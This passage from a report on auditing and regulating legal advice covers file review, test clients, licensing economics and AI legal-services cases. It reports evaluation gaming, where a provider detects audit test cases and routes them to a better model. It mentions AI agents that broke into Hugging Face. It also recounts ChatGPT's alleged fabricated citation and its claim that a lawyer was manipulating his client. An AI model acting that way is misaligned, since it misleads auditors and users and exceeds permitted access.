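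Training helped reviewers apply similar standards. In an early Scottish trial, one of two reviewers failed far more files than the other. They had treated missing notes differently and used different pass marks, and they agreed much more closely after settling both points. In the later national programme, only eight of 17 reviewers had failure rates within four percentage points of the group's norm after six months, but 14 of 16 did by the end of three years. Reviewers with similar failure rates may still disagree about which files should fail.

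Appeals correct some harsh grades but not lenient ones. In England and Wales, 207 of the first 1,016 civil providers reviewed had failed by late 2006. Of the 86 challenges to reviewers' grades recorded that year, 15 raised the grade and none lowered it. Under the Legal Aid Agency's current rules, providers can challenge only a failing grade. A client whose lawyer wrongly passed will not know to object, though senior reviewers or an independent expert check a fifth of the reports that give a bare pass.

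A file also contains only what the lawyer wrote down. If he never asked the dismissed worker about the faulty forklift truck she had reported, the reviewer may see a tidy file with sensible advice about unfair dismissal.

### Sending in test clients

A test client knows facts that a file may leave out. For the English study, Moorhead and colleagues recruited four people from acting and market research and trained them to present invented problems. Providers had agreed to be visited by test clients but did not know when. The test clients reported what the adviser told them, and the file reviewers judged whether the advice was right.

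The visits raised more concerns about the non-lawyers' advice than about the solicitors', the opposite of what the file review found, although the difference could have been due to chance. Volunteers often gave the first interview at the agencies, while the files mostly showed the work of paid specialists. The visits also showed that some people might never get advice, and no file review would have counted them. Firms declined the case in five of the 33 planned visits to solicitors, so those visits never took place. All 12 visits to agencies took place, but five required so much persistence that a real client might have given up.

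Test clients take a lot of work for the number of cases they cover. Each could make at most three visits a day, so 45 visits took at least 15 days of the actors' time, besides the work of writing the cases, training the actors and grading the advice. The visits covered little beyond the first interview, since an invented client can't take a claim to a hearing.

Providers may also recognise the test. The researchers left out welfare benefits and immigration because an adviser would probably telephone the government office and discover that the client did not exist. A provider that suspects a test can take more care than usual, which makes its ordinary service look better than it is.

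### Comparing results

Outcome statistics cover far more cases than file review does. In the English pilot, advisers filled in a form when they opened each case and again when they closed it. The system took almost a year to develop but produced data on 82,705 closed cases. After adjusting for the type of problem, the client and the time spent, Moorhead and colleagues estimated that solicitors were about a quarter as likely as non-lawyers to win money for a client in welfare benefits cases, and half as likely in employment cases. Results in housing were mixed.

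However, the advisers recorded their own results, and most cases produced nothing concrete to count because the client had mainly wanted advice. A case in which an adviser correctly told a client to drop a hopeless claim would look like a failure.

Easy cases can also make a poor provider look good. Firm A can be worse than firm B at both easy and hard cases and still have a higher overall win rate because a larger share of its cases are easy.

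| | Easy cases won | Hard cases won | Share of cases that are easy | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 65% | 25% | 80% | 57% |
| Firm B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor can correct for this by comparing easy cases with other easy cases, but only if someone recorded what made them easy. Publishing the overall win rates would also give firm B a reason to turn away clients with hard cases.

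Even with identical mixes of cases, the auditor needs a lot of them. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 50% win rate, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good firms. She needs about 385 cases from each firm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The first bracket reflects the two chances she has chosen, the second reflects how much luck affects each result, and 0.1 is the difference in win rates. To tell a 55% win rate from a 50% one, she would need about 1,560 cases from each firm. The dismissed worker needed only about 150 cases to judge her lawyer because that calculation assumed she already knew how often good and poor lawyers win.

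### Utah's complaint figures

Complaints are easy to count, but clients rarely complain about errors they cannot see. Their feedback may also depend on the result of the case. Defence lawyers told the campaign group Transform Justice that few clients answer requests for feedback, and that those who do mostly judge the service by whether they got off.

Utah has used complaints to monitor its regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses can offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbid. The state's Supreme Court opened the sandbox in 2020. These businesses can have owners or advisers who are not lawyers, according to IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver.

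Early on, IAALS's *Data from Utah’s Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* reported one harm-related complaint per 1,500 services, based on only two complaints. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* reported 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services by January 2024, nine of them about a defined harm to the client. Those nine amount to about one per 8,400 services, or 0.012%, slightly above the "fewer than 0.01%" that IAALS gives.

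The wills study showed that bad work can be common even where complaints are rare, so fears of harm could still be justified despite these figures. The rate of harm would be 0.012% if every harmed client complained, but about 1.2%, or roughly 900 people, if only one in 100 did.

The sandbox's three audits of service quality are better evidence, because they did not depend on clients noticing a problem. They found no material or substantial harm and rated the services at least satisfactory. But they concentrated on businesses in the sandbox's "moderate innovation" category, so they provide less evidence about more unusual services. IAALS also has a stake in the results, since Utah based the sandbox largely on a model IAALS published in 2019.

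Utah's figures are of little use for judging AI advice given without a lawyer. Software delivered over 550 of the first 3,000 or so services, but lawyers were involved, and the complaint totals combine complaints about software with those about human advisers. The share of delivery models involving lawyers later rose from 72% to 79%. IAALS warns in its interim evaluation that high entry costs and complexity may limit the sandbox's wider effect.

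### Testing software again after an update

Test clients are much cheaper when the adviser is software. One model cost $0.12 per task on Harvey's benchmark, and at that rate 300 test cases would cost $36 to run. Experts would still have to write the cases and agree on the right answers, but they could reuse most of that work.

The auditor can also concentrate on rare and dangerous situations. If 1% of clients have already signed a settlement, 300 random files will include only about three such cases, but she can write 300 test cases about settlements. She can also leave out a decisive fact, as *LexPilot* did, to see whether the software asks for it. If it doesn't, she has found an error that a review of files with all the key facts could miss.

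Software providers can recognise tests too, from the auditor's accounts or repeated wording. They could then send those conversations to a better model, or adjust the system until it passes those particular cases. The auditor needs some new cases each time, and ordinary accounts that the provider cannot identify as hers. She also needs a random sample of real conversations, because a system can pass invented cases and still advise real clients badly.

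If the provider changes the model, its instructions or the documents it searches, 300 error-free answers from the old version no longer put an upper limit on the new version's error rate. Even a one-line change to the instructions can matter, as it did in Erlei's markets.

Rerunning the old cases on the new version reduces the time experts need to check it. If the new version reaches a different conclusion in 30 of 300 cases, experts can start with those 30, which would take about 35 hours at the legal aid rate, instead of 350 hours for all 300. They should also sample the other 270, because an answer can reach the same conclusion with worse reasons or a missing warning. Because an LLM's answers vary between runs, the auditor should run each case several times on both versions before attributing a difference to the update. If the law has changed, some answers that used to be correct will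 now be wrong.

Outcome statistics arrive too late to catch a bad update. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 dismissal claims a year, each claim takes a year to finish, and the firm updates its software every three months. Each version would handle only about 250 claims, too few to reliably tell a 60% win rate from a 50% one, and the results would arrive months after the firm had replaced that version. The regulator could instead require the firm to try each update on a small share of new clients, with a lawyer reviewing the advice they receive, until the update has passed its tests.

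## Deciding who may offer AI legal services

Audits can show how well a provider serves its clients, but someone must also decide who may take clients. In the United States, giving tailored legal advice without a licence is generally the unauthorised practice of law. England and Wales lets anyone give most legal advice and reserves only some work, such as conducting a court case, for authorised people and firms.

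### When a licence helps

If clients cannot recognise good advisers, they will not pay extra for them, and the good ones may leave for better-paid work. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland studied whether a minimum standard can prevent this.

Suppose four advisers each have one client. Their advice is worth £400, £800, £1,200 and £1,600, and they could earn £100, £280, £450 and £560 in other work. Clients cannot tell them apart, so every client pays the same fee, which is half the average value of the advice on offer. With all four in the market, the fee is £500 and the best adviser leaves. The fee then falls to £400 and the next best leaves. The two who remain charge £300.

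If a regulator bars anyone whose advice is worth less than £800, the other three advisers can charge £600, and all of them stay in the market. The total gain in the table is the value of the advice minus what the advisers could have earned elsewhere.

| Minimum standard | Advisers who work | Fee | Total gain | Best adviser's gain over other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | £300 | £820 | He leaves |
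| £800 | 3 | £600 | £2,310 | £40 |
| £1,200 | 2 | £700 | £1,790 | £140 |
| £1,600 | 1 | £800 | £1,040 | £240 |

The best adviser would choose the strictest standard, even though the market then gains less than half as much as it does at £800. Leland likewise concluded that minimum standards help in some markets, but that a profession setting its own standards will probably set them too high.

Michael Metzger re-examined the theory in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that hidden quality is a general problem, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. The case for one is weaker if the best providers would stay in the market without it. A company with good software may be able to serve another client for pennies, so a low fee won't necessarily drive it out, though it still has to recover the cost of building and testing the system.

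### Who loses from a licence

One objection to licensing is that it prices out people it should protect. A client with £400 to spend can hire an adviser who charges £300, and on average she gets advice worth £600. If licensing raises the fee to £600, she gets no advice.

The effect of banning AI legal services depends on what people would do without them. Suppose software gives the right answer 80% of the time and lawyers 90%, while people without help get it right 50% of the time. A ban raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points for users who hire a lawyer instead, and lowers it by 30 points for those who get no help. The ban does more harm than good if over a quarter of users would go without help. If the software is right only 60% of the time, that threshold rises to three-quarters.

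Certification costs such clients less. Anyone may give advice, but only those who meet the standard may use a protected title. The blog Healthcare Economist notes that Leland himself thought certification would probably be better than licensing. In the example, the weakest adviser could keep working for £200 without a certificate, and the total gain would rise to £2,610. But clients must notice that he has no certificate and know what that means, and many already wrongly assume that all will-writers are regulated.

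The other objection is that licensing shelters lawyers from competition. Kalish recounts that many American states let almost anyone practise law in the early and mid-1800s. An 1842 New Hampshire law gave every citizen over 21 that right. Illinois required a licence, and in 1841 its Supreme Court justified the requirement as protecting clients from the ignorance of "pretenders". By the late 1800s companies were doing legal work without lawyers and competing with the profession, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

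A rule that benefits lawyers can still protect clients, so evidence about the quality of legal work is more useful for judging the rule than lawyers' motives are. That evidence shows little advantage for lawyers. In the English legal aid study, reviewers failed the same share of lawyers' and non-lawyers' files. However, those non-lawyers worked for organisations that the state funded and monitored, so the result does not show that unsupervised advisers would do as well.

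### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in an Illinois federal court on 4 March. The complaint gives only Nippon Life's account, and no court has yet decided whether its claims are right.

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy until Nippon Life stopped them in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all claims related to the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and omissions and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied that there were no such errors and that the case could not be reopened.

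She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that he was, and that he had dismissed her perspective and was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, allegedly drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. In it she argued that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. In February 2025 the judge refused, holding that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had just started another case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

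Accounts differ on how many documents she filed. The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) puts the number at 44 or more, and Kalish puts it at over 60, but the lists in the complaint add up to 88. For the original case, the complaint lists the motion to reopen, 21 later motions, a subpoena and eight notices. For the newer case, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One document is on both of the newer case's lists and is counted once in the total. These totals leave out her complaints in the newer case.

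Nippon Life attributes the filings to ChatGPT partly because of their style and icons. One filing cited a decision called Carr v. Gateway, but no such decision appears at the reference given, and ChatGPT gave the same false reference when asked about the case. This evidence is suggestive but does not prove that ChatGPT wrote every document.

The insurer alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement agreement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It did not sue Dela Torre in this case.

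In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, as RTÉ reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that deciding whether her arguments were appropriate was up to the judge in her cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a tool that uses statistics to predict words.

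Nippon Life replied that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI showed its own intent by how it trained the model. It also cited OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on what they knew, which Nippon Life considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT a word predictor. On a related argument about intent, OpenAI says the test is whether the AI desired the result, and that persistence is not enough to show intent.

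Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a book of legal forms can also be useful without intending anything. But OpenAI chose to offer the service, so it may still be practising law even though ChatGPT lacks intent.

The claim that OpenAI induced the breach looks weak on Nippon Life's own account, because Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before she asked ChatGPT about his reply. The licensing claim is harder to dismiss. Illinois courts have defined the practice of law to include "all advice to clients", and Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon Life relied on the older Illinois statute on unlicensed persons, while Kalish considers the 1917 ban on the practice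 of law by corporations the more obvious fit. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT is not a person, the ruling may do little to clarify the corporate ban. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

The licensing claim also does not depend on whether the advice was wrong, because under Nippon Life's theory ChatGPT would have needed a licence even if it had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right. She had a licensed lawyer who gave her the correct answer, but she could not tell that it was better than the chatbot's.

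Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the real failure was in the product's design, and that developers should build systems that cannot cross from legal information into legal advice. Such a design would have stopped ChatGPT from assessing the lawyer's letter. It would also stop a chatbot from working out the dismissed worker's own deadline, which is more useful to her than the general rule. OpenAI has instead put a limit in its terms, which leaves users to distinguish information from advice. According to the complaint, the terms have barred people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice since 29 October 2025.

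### Three ways to regulate providers

Governments can restrict legal advice to lawyers, authorise other providers, or let providers operate and act against those that mislead or harm people.

| Approach | What the authorities check | Bad advice it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Whether the adviser is a licensed lawyer | Lawyers' own mistakes, and advice people get from chatbots anyway |
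| Authorisation | The firm's staff, systems and safeguards | Mistakes in individual cases, unless someone keeps testing |
| Correction afterwards | Advertising claims, or harm that someone has reported | Mistakes that nobody notices |

### Restricting advice to lawyers

New York's licensing law applies even to help with a one-page form. Debt claims make up about a quarter of the cases filed in the state's courts, and 70% to 90% of the people sued do not respond, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. The state offers defendants a form with boxes to tick, but some of the boxes require legal knowledge, such as the one for laches, a defence based on the creditor's unreasonable delay.

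The non-profit Upsolve wants to train non-lawyer volunteers to help people complete the form for free. The volunteers would follow a guide reviewed by outside experts, and they would not draft other documents or appear in court. Both sides agree that this would break New York's law, which treats individual advice as the practice of law and allows criminal penalties. Upsolve argues that the ban violates its right to free speech.

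Outsiders can judge quality much more easily here than in most legal work, because they can check the guide and compare a sample of completed forms with it. Someone who would otherwise ignore the lawsuit usually has little to lose from imperfect help. But a volunteer's mistake could hurt someone who would otherwise have gone to a lawyer or answered the lawsuit correctly on their own.

A judge let the programme operate in 2022, after finding that the law would probably fail the strictest free-speech test. In September 2025 the Second Circuit agreed that the law restricts speech but held that a more lenient test applies. Under that test, the state must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. On 5 March 2026 another judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed Upsolve's case. He found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting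 people from incompetent or unethical representation (Bloomberg Law, *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit*, 2026). He also wrote that the state need not choose the rule that restricts speech least (opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*, 2026).

Upsolve has appealed. According to Shapiro and Burrus in *Amicus Brief*, the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's ruling, and the case has returned to the Second Circuit. They support Upsolve and argue that New York should have to produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms people, which Kaplan did not require. In June, *Upsolve v. James* (Berry and Greenberg, 2026) announced another brief supporting Upsolve.

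Two paralegals are making a similar argument in North Carolina, where a judge held that the licensing law regulates conduct, not speech. Law360's *Paralegals Take NC Legal Advice Law Challenge To 4th Circ* (2026) reports that their appeal relies on Chiles v. Salazar, a recent Supreme Court decision that they say prevents states from avoiding free-speech scrutiny by relabelling advice as professional conduct.

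These cases concern human advisers, but they matter for AI because a ban on human help may send people to chatbots. The Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026) quotes a lawyer for Upsolve as saying that New Yorkers already get legal advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". If the state stops the volunteers but not the chatbots, people will lose the advisers whose work is easier to check.

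*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York legislators have advanced a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Such a rule could stop a chatbot from misleading the dismissed worker about who is advising her, but a chatbot with a clear disclaimer could still tell her to refuse a good offer.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows professionals, including lawyers, to use AI only in a supporting role, with human intellectual work predominating, and requires them to tell clients which systems they use. Clients cannot see how a lawyer divided the work, so they depend on the lawyer to comply. More human work also does not guarantee a better result. In the Los Angeles debt trial, students using the assistant were only about as accurate as the assistant was alone. The duty to tell clients could also lead some good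 lawyers to avoid AI, as skilled experts did in Erlei and Meub's experiment. The law does not help people who consult a chatbot without a lawyer.

### Authorising firms that rely on software

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has begun to authorise firms whose software does most of the legal work. In May 2025 it approved Garfield AI, which helps people recover unpaid debts. According to the SRA's announcement, the system cannot propose case law, where fabrication is a particular risk. Clients must approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for the work.

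A year later the firm won its first trial (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 2026). Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, said a hospitality business owed her £7,000 for human resources work. Garfield's software produced the letters and court documents, and helped her dispute the business's counterclaim and prepare the witness statements and trial papers. Garfield then instructed a junior barrister, who represented her at the three-hour trial on 14 May 2026. The court awarded her the £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

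She paid about £400 in Garfield fees, a figure that presumably comes from the firm or its client and may not be the whole cost of the case. If the barrister and court fees cost her another £1,000, the total would still be low for a £7,000 claim. Assuming losing cost nothing more, she would then have needed a 20% chance of winning to break even, compared with 6% for the £400 alone.

The win shows that the service can take a disputed claim to trial with a barrister's help, but one win is weak evidence of quality. The SRA could learn much more by reviewing all of Garfield's claims, including those that clients dropped or settled. Approving a firm before it opens cannot replace this review, because a firm with sensible safeguards can still give poor advice. For that reason, Utah's sandbox continued to monitor providers after allowing them to operate.

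LawFairy, another SRA-authorised firm, uses generative AI to support its interface but not to decide legal questions. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that its system applies written rules to the client's answers and covers more than 70 British immigration and nationality routes. An assessment costs £149, and clients can pay separately for a solicitor from the firm's referral panel.

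LawFairy says its first completed consumer case involved a Swiss man whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right category, but he still needed a solicitor, who found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application to approval in September 2026. He had already discovered the adviser's mistake when he came to the firm, so the case does not show how the service would help someone who suspects nothing.

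Fixed rules make it easier for an auditor to check the quality that clients cannot judge. The same answers always lead to the same conclusion, so she can trace a mistake to a particular rule and needs to run each test case only once, rather than several times as with an LLM. However, one wrong rule can affect everyone on the same visa route, and the system can use only the facts its questions bring out. Fixed rules also suit visa categories better than the dismissed worker's decision about £22,000, which depends on how a tribunal would see her evidence.

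### Acting against false claims

The FTC used the third approach against DoNotPay, an American company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check it. The company agreed to settle. The final order, issued in early 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

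When clients cannot judge the quality of legal advice, asking providers for evidence of their advertising claims is a more suitable way to enforce the law than waiting for complaints. The FTC could ask the company for the tests behind its advertising, so it did not have to find a customer who had recognised bad advice. If agencies did this regularly, providers would have a reason to run those tests before making such claims.

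But a company can avoid this kind of penalty by making no promises about quality, and OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. The penalty was also small. If unsupported advertising earned a company $1 million in profit, a $193,000 payment would not deter it even if enforcement were certain. And an order about advertising does not reopen a case that a customer lost because of bad advice.

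## What protects the client when the advice is bad

A client's chance of being compensated for money lost through bad legal advice depends on who gave the advice. A lawyer who uses AI owes the client the same duties as one who does not, and so does a regulated AI firm such as Garfield. New York has no licence for firms of that kind, so the table gives only the English position for them.

| Protection | Lawyer with AI, England | Lawyer with AI, New York | Regulated AI firm, England | AI alone |
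|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the firm | Uncertain |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Complaints body | Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation | Grievance committee, which can discipline the lawyer | Legal Ombudsman | None for legal advice |
| Duties of loyalty and confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No professional duties, only privacy law and the provider's own policy |
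| Legal privilege | Yes | Yes | Probably, if a solicitor supervises the advice | No, though preparation for a court case may have some protection |

The Legal Ombudsman is free for clients and can award up to £50,000 for poor service, even if nobody was negligent. A New York client usually has to sue for compensation, and her lawyer may have no insurance to pay it.

### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, the client must prove that the lawyer owed her a duty of care, that his work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, and that she would have done better without the mistake. The duty is rarely in dispute once he has taken her on, but the other two are harder to prove.

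Suppose the dismissed worker refuses £22,000 on her lawyer's advice and loses at the hearing. If a competent lawyer would have given her a 60% chance of winning £40,000, the advice was reasonable and she has no claim. If the figure would have been 30%, a hearing was worth only £12,000 on average and the advice may have been negligent. She must still prove that she would have taken the £22,000 if her lawyer had told her that her chance was 30%.

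A missed deadline is easier to prove than bad advice, but the court still has to value a case that was never heard. English courts usually award the value of the lost chance, so a client who lost a 40% chance of winning £40,000 would get £16,000. In New York the client has to show that she would have won, so she would recover nothing for a 40% chance.

She also has to suspect a mistake before she can claim, which is unlikely if her lawyer overlooked the forklift truck. If she used AI instead, a saved conversation is better evidence of the advice than her memory of a meeting would be. But it also records what she left out, which the provider can use to blame her.

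### When skipping the check is cheaper

Suppose a mistake costs a client £20,000, clients notice 10% of such mistakes, and half of the resulting claims succeed. The mistake then costs the provider £1,000 on average (£20,000 × 10% × 50%). If a check that would prevent the mistake costs £1,500, the provider saves £500 by skipping it, even though the client loses £20,000.

The incentive is weaker still when the provider doesn't know which cases contain a mistake. If one case in 20 contains a mistake, a check that catches every mistake is worth £1,000 per case to clients but only £50 to the provider. These rates are invented, and many lawyers check their work out of conscience or fear of discipline. But a provider that cared only about money would check far too little unless clients noticed many more mistakes.

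The main counter-argument is that finding one flaw in software can reveal every client it affected. Suppose a flaw costs 200 clients £20,000 each, and the testing that would have caught it costs £300,000, again £1,500 per client. At least one of the 200 will almost certainly notice. If the firm compensates only those who notice and win, it can expect to pay £200,000. If one complaint leads to a search of the records and everyone learns of the flaw, it can expect to pay £2 million. The testing is therefore worthwhile for the firm if the chance of such a search is more than about 6%.

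This argument is strong for regulated AI firms, whose records a regulator can demand. English solicitors must also be open with clients when things go wrong. A firm could still settle quietly with the one client who complained, and a small firm facing £2 million in claims might close. The argument is much weaker for a general chatbot, because its provider has no equivalent professional duty to look for the other victims.

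### What chatbot providers accept responsibility for

A person who relies only on a chatbot may struggle to show that its provider owed her a duty of care. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that someone who gives careless advice can be liable to a person who relies on it. But the defendant bank escaped liability because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". A chatbot provider can argue that its disclaimers have the same effect.

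*Emerging Perils Of Ai Providing Legal Advice* (Ware, 2026) describes Nippon Life's claim that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and was complicit because it did not prohibit this until October 2025. OpenAI's ban on tailored legal advice may now help it argue that a user who relied on such advice was ignoring the terms, but the ban does little to protect that user if ChatGPT answers anyway.

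In 2025, OpenAI's American terms also limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. With a $100 limit and the detection rates above, a $20,000 mistake would cost OpenAI $5 on average. English law does not let a business that sells services to consumers exclude liability for careless work, but it is unclear how far that rule applies to a free chatbot.

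### What insurers cover

English solicitors' insurers may use only the exclusions that the Solicitors Regulation Authority permits. These have not included AI mistakes, so a solicitor's insurance should cover a valid claim whichever tools he used. American insurers have more freedom. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion of claims arising from AI for professional liability and other policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026. Meanwhile, the start-up Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly. A New York client's lawyer may have no insurance, and if he does have it, she is unlikely to know whether it covers AI mistakes.

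In principle, insurers could make providers more careful by charging careless ones higher premiums, but insurers pay only for mistakes that clients discover. On the figures above, an insurer expects to pay £1,000 for each £20,000 mistake, so it has no financial reason to insist on a £1,500 check.

An insurer has much more reason to worry about one software flaw that affects many clients, and the cover may be too small to compensate them all. English law firms that are companies must insure for at least £3 million per claim, but insurers can treat claims from similar mistakes in related matters as a single claim. If 200 clients each proved a £20,000 loss and a court treated their claims as one, the minimum cover would fall £1 million short of their £4 million in losses.

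### How the fee changes the incentive

How a client pays her lawyer also affects whether he checks the AI's work. Suppose again that a check takes ten hours of the lawyer's time, worth £150 an hour, and would prevent a £20,000 loss.

| Fee | What the check does for the lawyer | Main risk to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Adds £1,500 to the bill | Unnecessary work, or hours he did not work |
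| Fixed | Costs £1,500 of his time and saves £1,000 in expected claims | Too little work |
| 30% of the money won | Costs £1,500 of his time and protects £6,000 of his fee | Settling too early |

Under a success fee, a mistake that costs the client money also costs the lawyer money, even if neither of them notices it. A success fee is therefore the only one of the three protections that does not depend on the client's ability to judge the lawyer's work. It cannot help with a will, though, because a will doesn't win the client any money.

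A success fee can still encourage a lawyer to settle too early. At 30%, he earns £6,600 if his client, a dismissed worker, accepts £22,000. If she has a 60% chance of winning £40,000 at a hearing, he earns £7,200 on average by going ahead with it. The extra £600 does not cover the £1,500 he would spend on preparation, although his client would gain £1,400 on average after paying his fee. If AI cut the cost of preparation to £300, he would gain from the hearing too.

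AI can also reduce the income of lawyers who charge by the hour. If it cuts ten hours of research to three, a lawyer who bills honestly at £150 an hour loses £1,050. To make up the loss, he can raise his rate, find other work or bill for time he did not spend. A client who sees "research, ten hours" on a bill cannot tell whether it took three. A formal opinion from the Alabama State Bar warns lawyers to be open about their use of AI so that they do not inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

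A fixed fee removes the lawyer's reason to pad the bill, but it also lets him keep the time AI saves, including the time he saves by not checking its output. In the English legal aid pilot, quality was worst among solicitors on a fixed payment. A client who chooses a fixed fee could therefore ask that the agreed work include checking and a list of the sources her lawyer has read.

### When the other side can read the conversation

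Even a client who gets good advice can be harmed if her opponent gets to read what she told her adviser. Legal privilege normally prevents this when the adviser is a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to outline possible defences, and some of what he typed came from his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

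Rakoff denied privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude at his lawyers' direction. Rakoff thought the third reason was a closer call, and said that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. He also held that Heppner gave up any privilege over information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude.

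The reasoning relied partly on Claude's disclaimer that it cannot give formal legal advice. Such a disclaimer can therefore weaken both a client's claim against the provider and her claim to privacy.

Other American courts have protected conversations with chatbots under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

| Case in 2026 | Who used the AI | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
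| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan | Plaintiff in a job discrimination case, without a lawyer | Yes |
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers | No |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado | Plaintiff in a job discrimination case, without a lawyer | Yes, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas | Party to a business dispute | Yes, with some disclosure |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York | Defendant in a civil case, without a lawyer | Yes |

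These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares herself, whereas Rakoff applied a criminal-law standard that covers material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* explains that the *Morgan* judge also saw a person without a lawyer as both client and advocate. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) points out that none of the rulings makes a chatbot's advice privileged the way a lawyer's is.

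Courts disagree about what happens when someone shares information with an AI company. The *Warner* judge held that sharing does not end work-product protection unless the information is likely to reach the opponent. Otherwise, he wrote, using AI "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", as Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports. The Texas court expressly rejected *Heppner*, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court Work Product Protection Can Extend*.

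A client's chatbot conversations can have less protection when she has a lawyer. In the Massachusetts case *Shealy v. Seaside*, a businessman's romantic partner put his documents into ChatGPT and asked for a reply to a letter about a possible loan default. The court refused to protect the result because the businessman had a lawyer who had not directed the work, as Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* explains. A client who secretly asks a chatbot to check her lawyer's advice is in a similar position. She can reduce the risk by asking her lawyer before using the chatbot, or by asking it about the law in general without uploading the lawyer's letter.

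Critics think *Heppner* treats software as if it were a person. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, compare using Claude to writing in an online word processor, which does not end confidentiality. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, reply that Anthropic trains on users' conversations unless they opt out, and that researchers have made models reproduce parts of their training data. They accept that the risk of disclosure through training may be very small, and prosecutors got Heppner's documents from his home, not from a model. The critics are more persuasive about confidentiality than about work product, where earlier appeal rulings left Rakoff little room to decide differently.

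### The English warning

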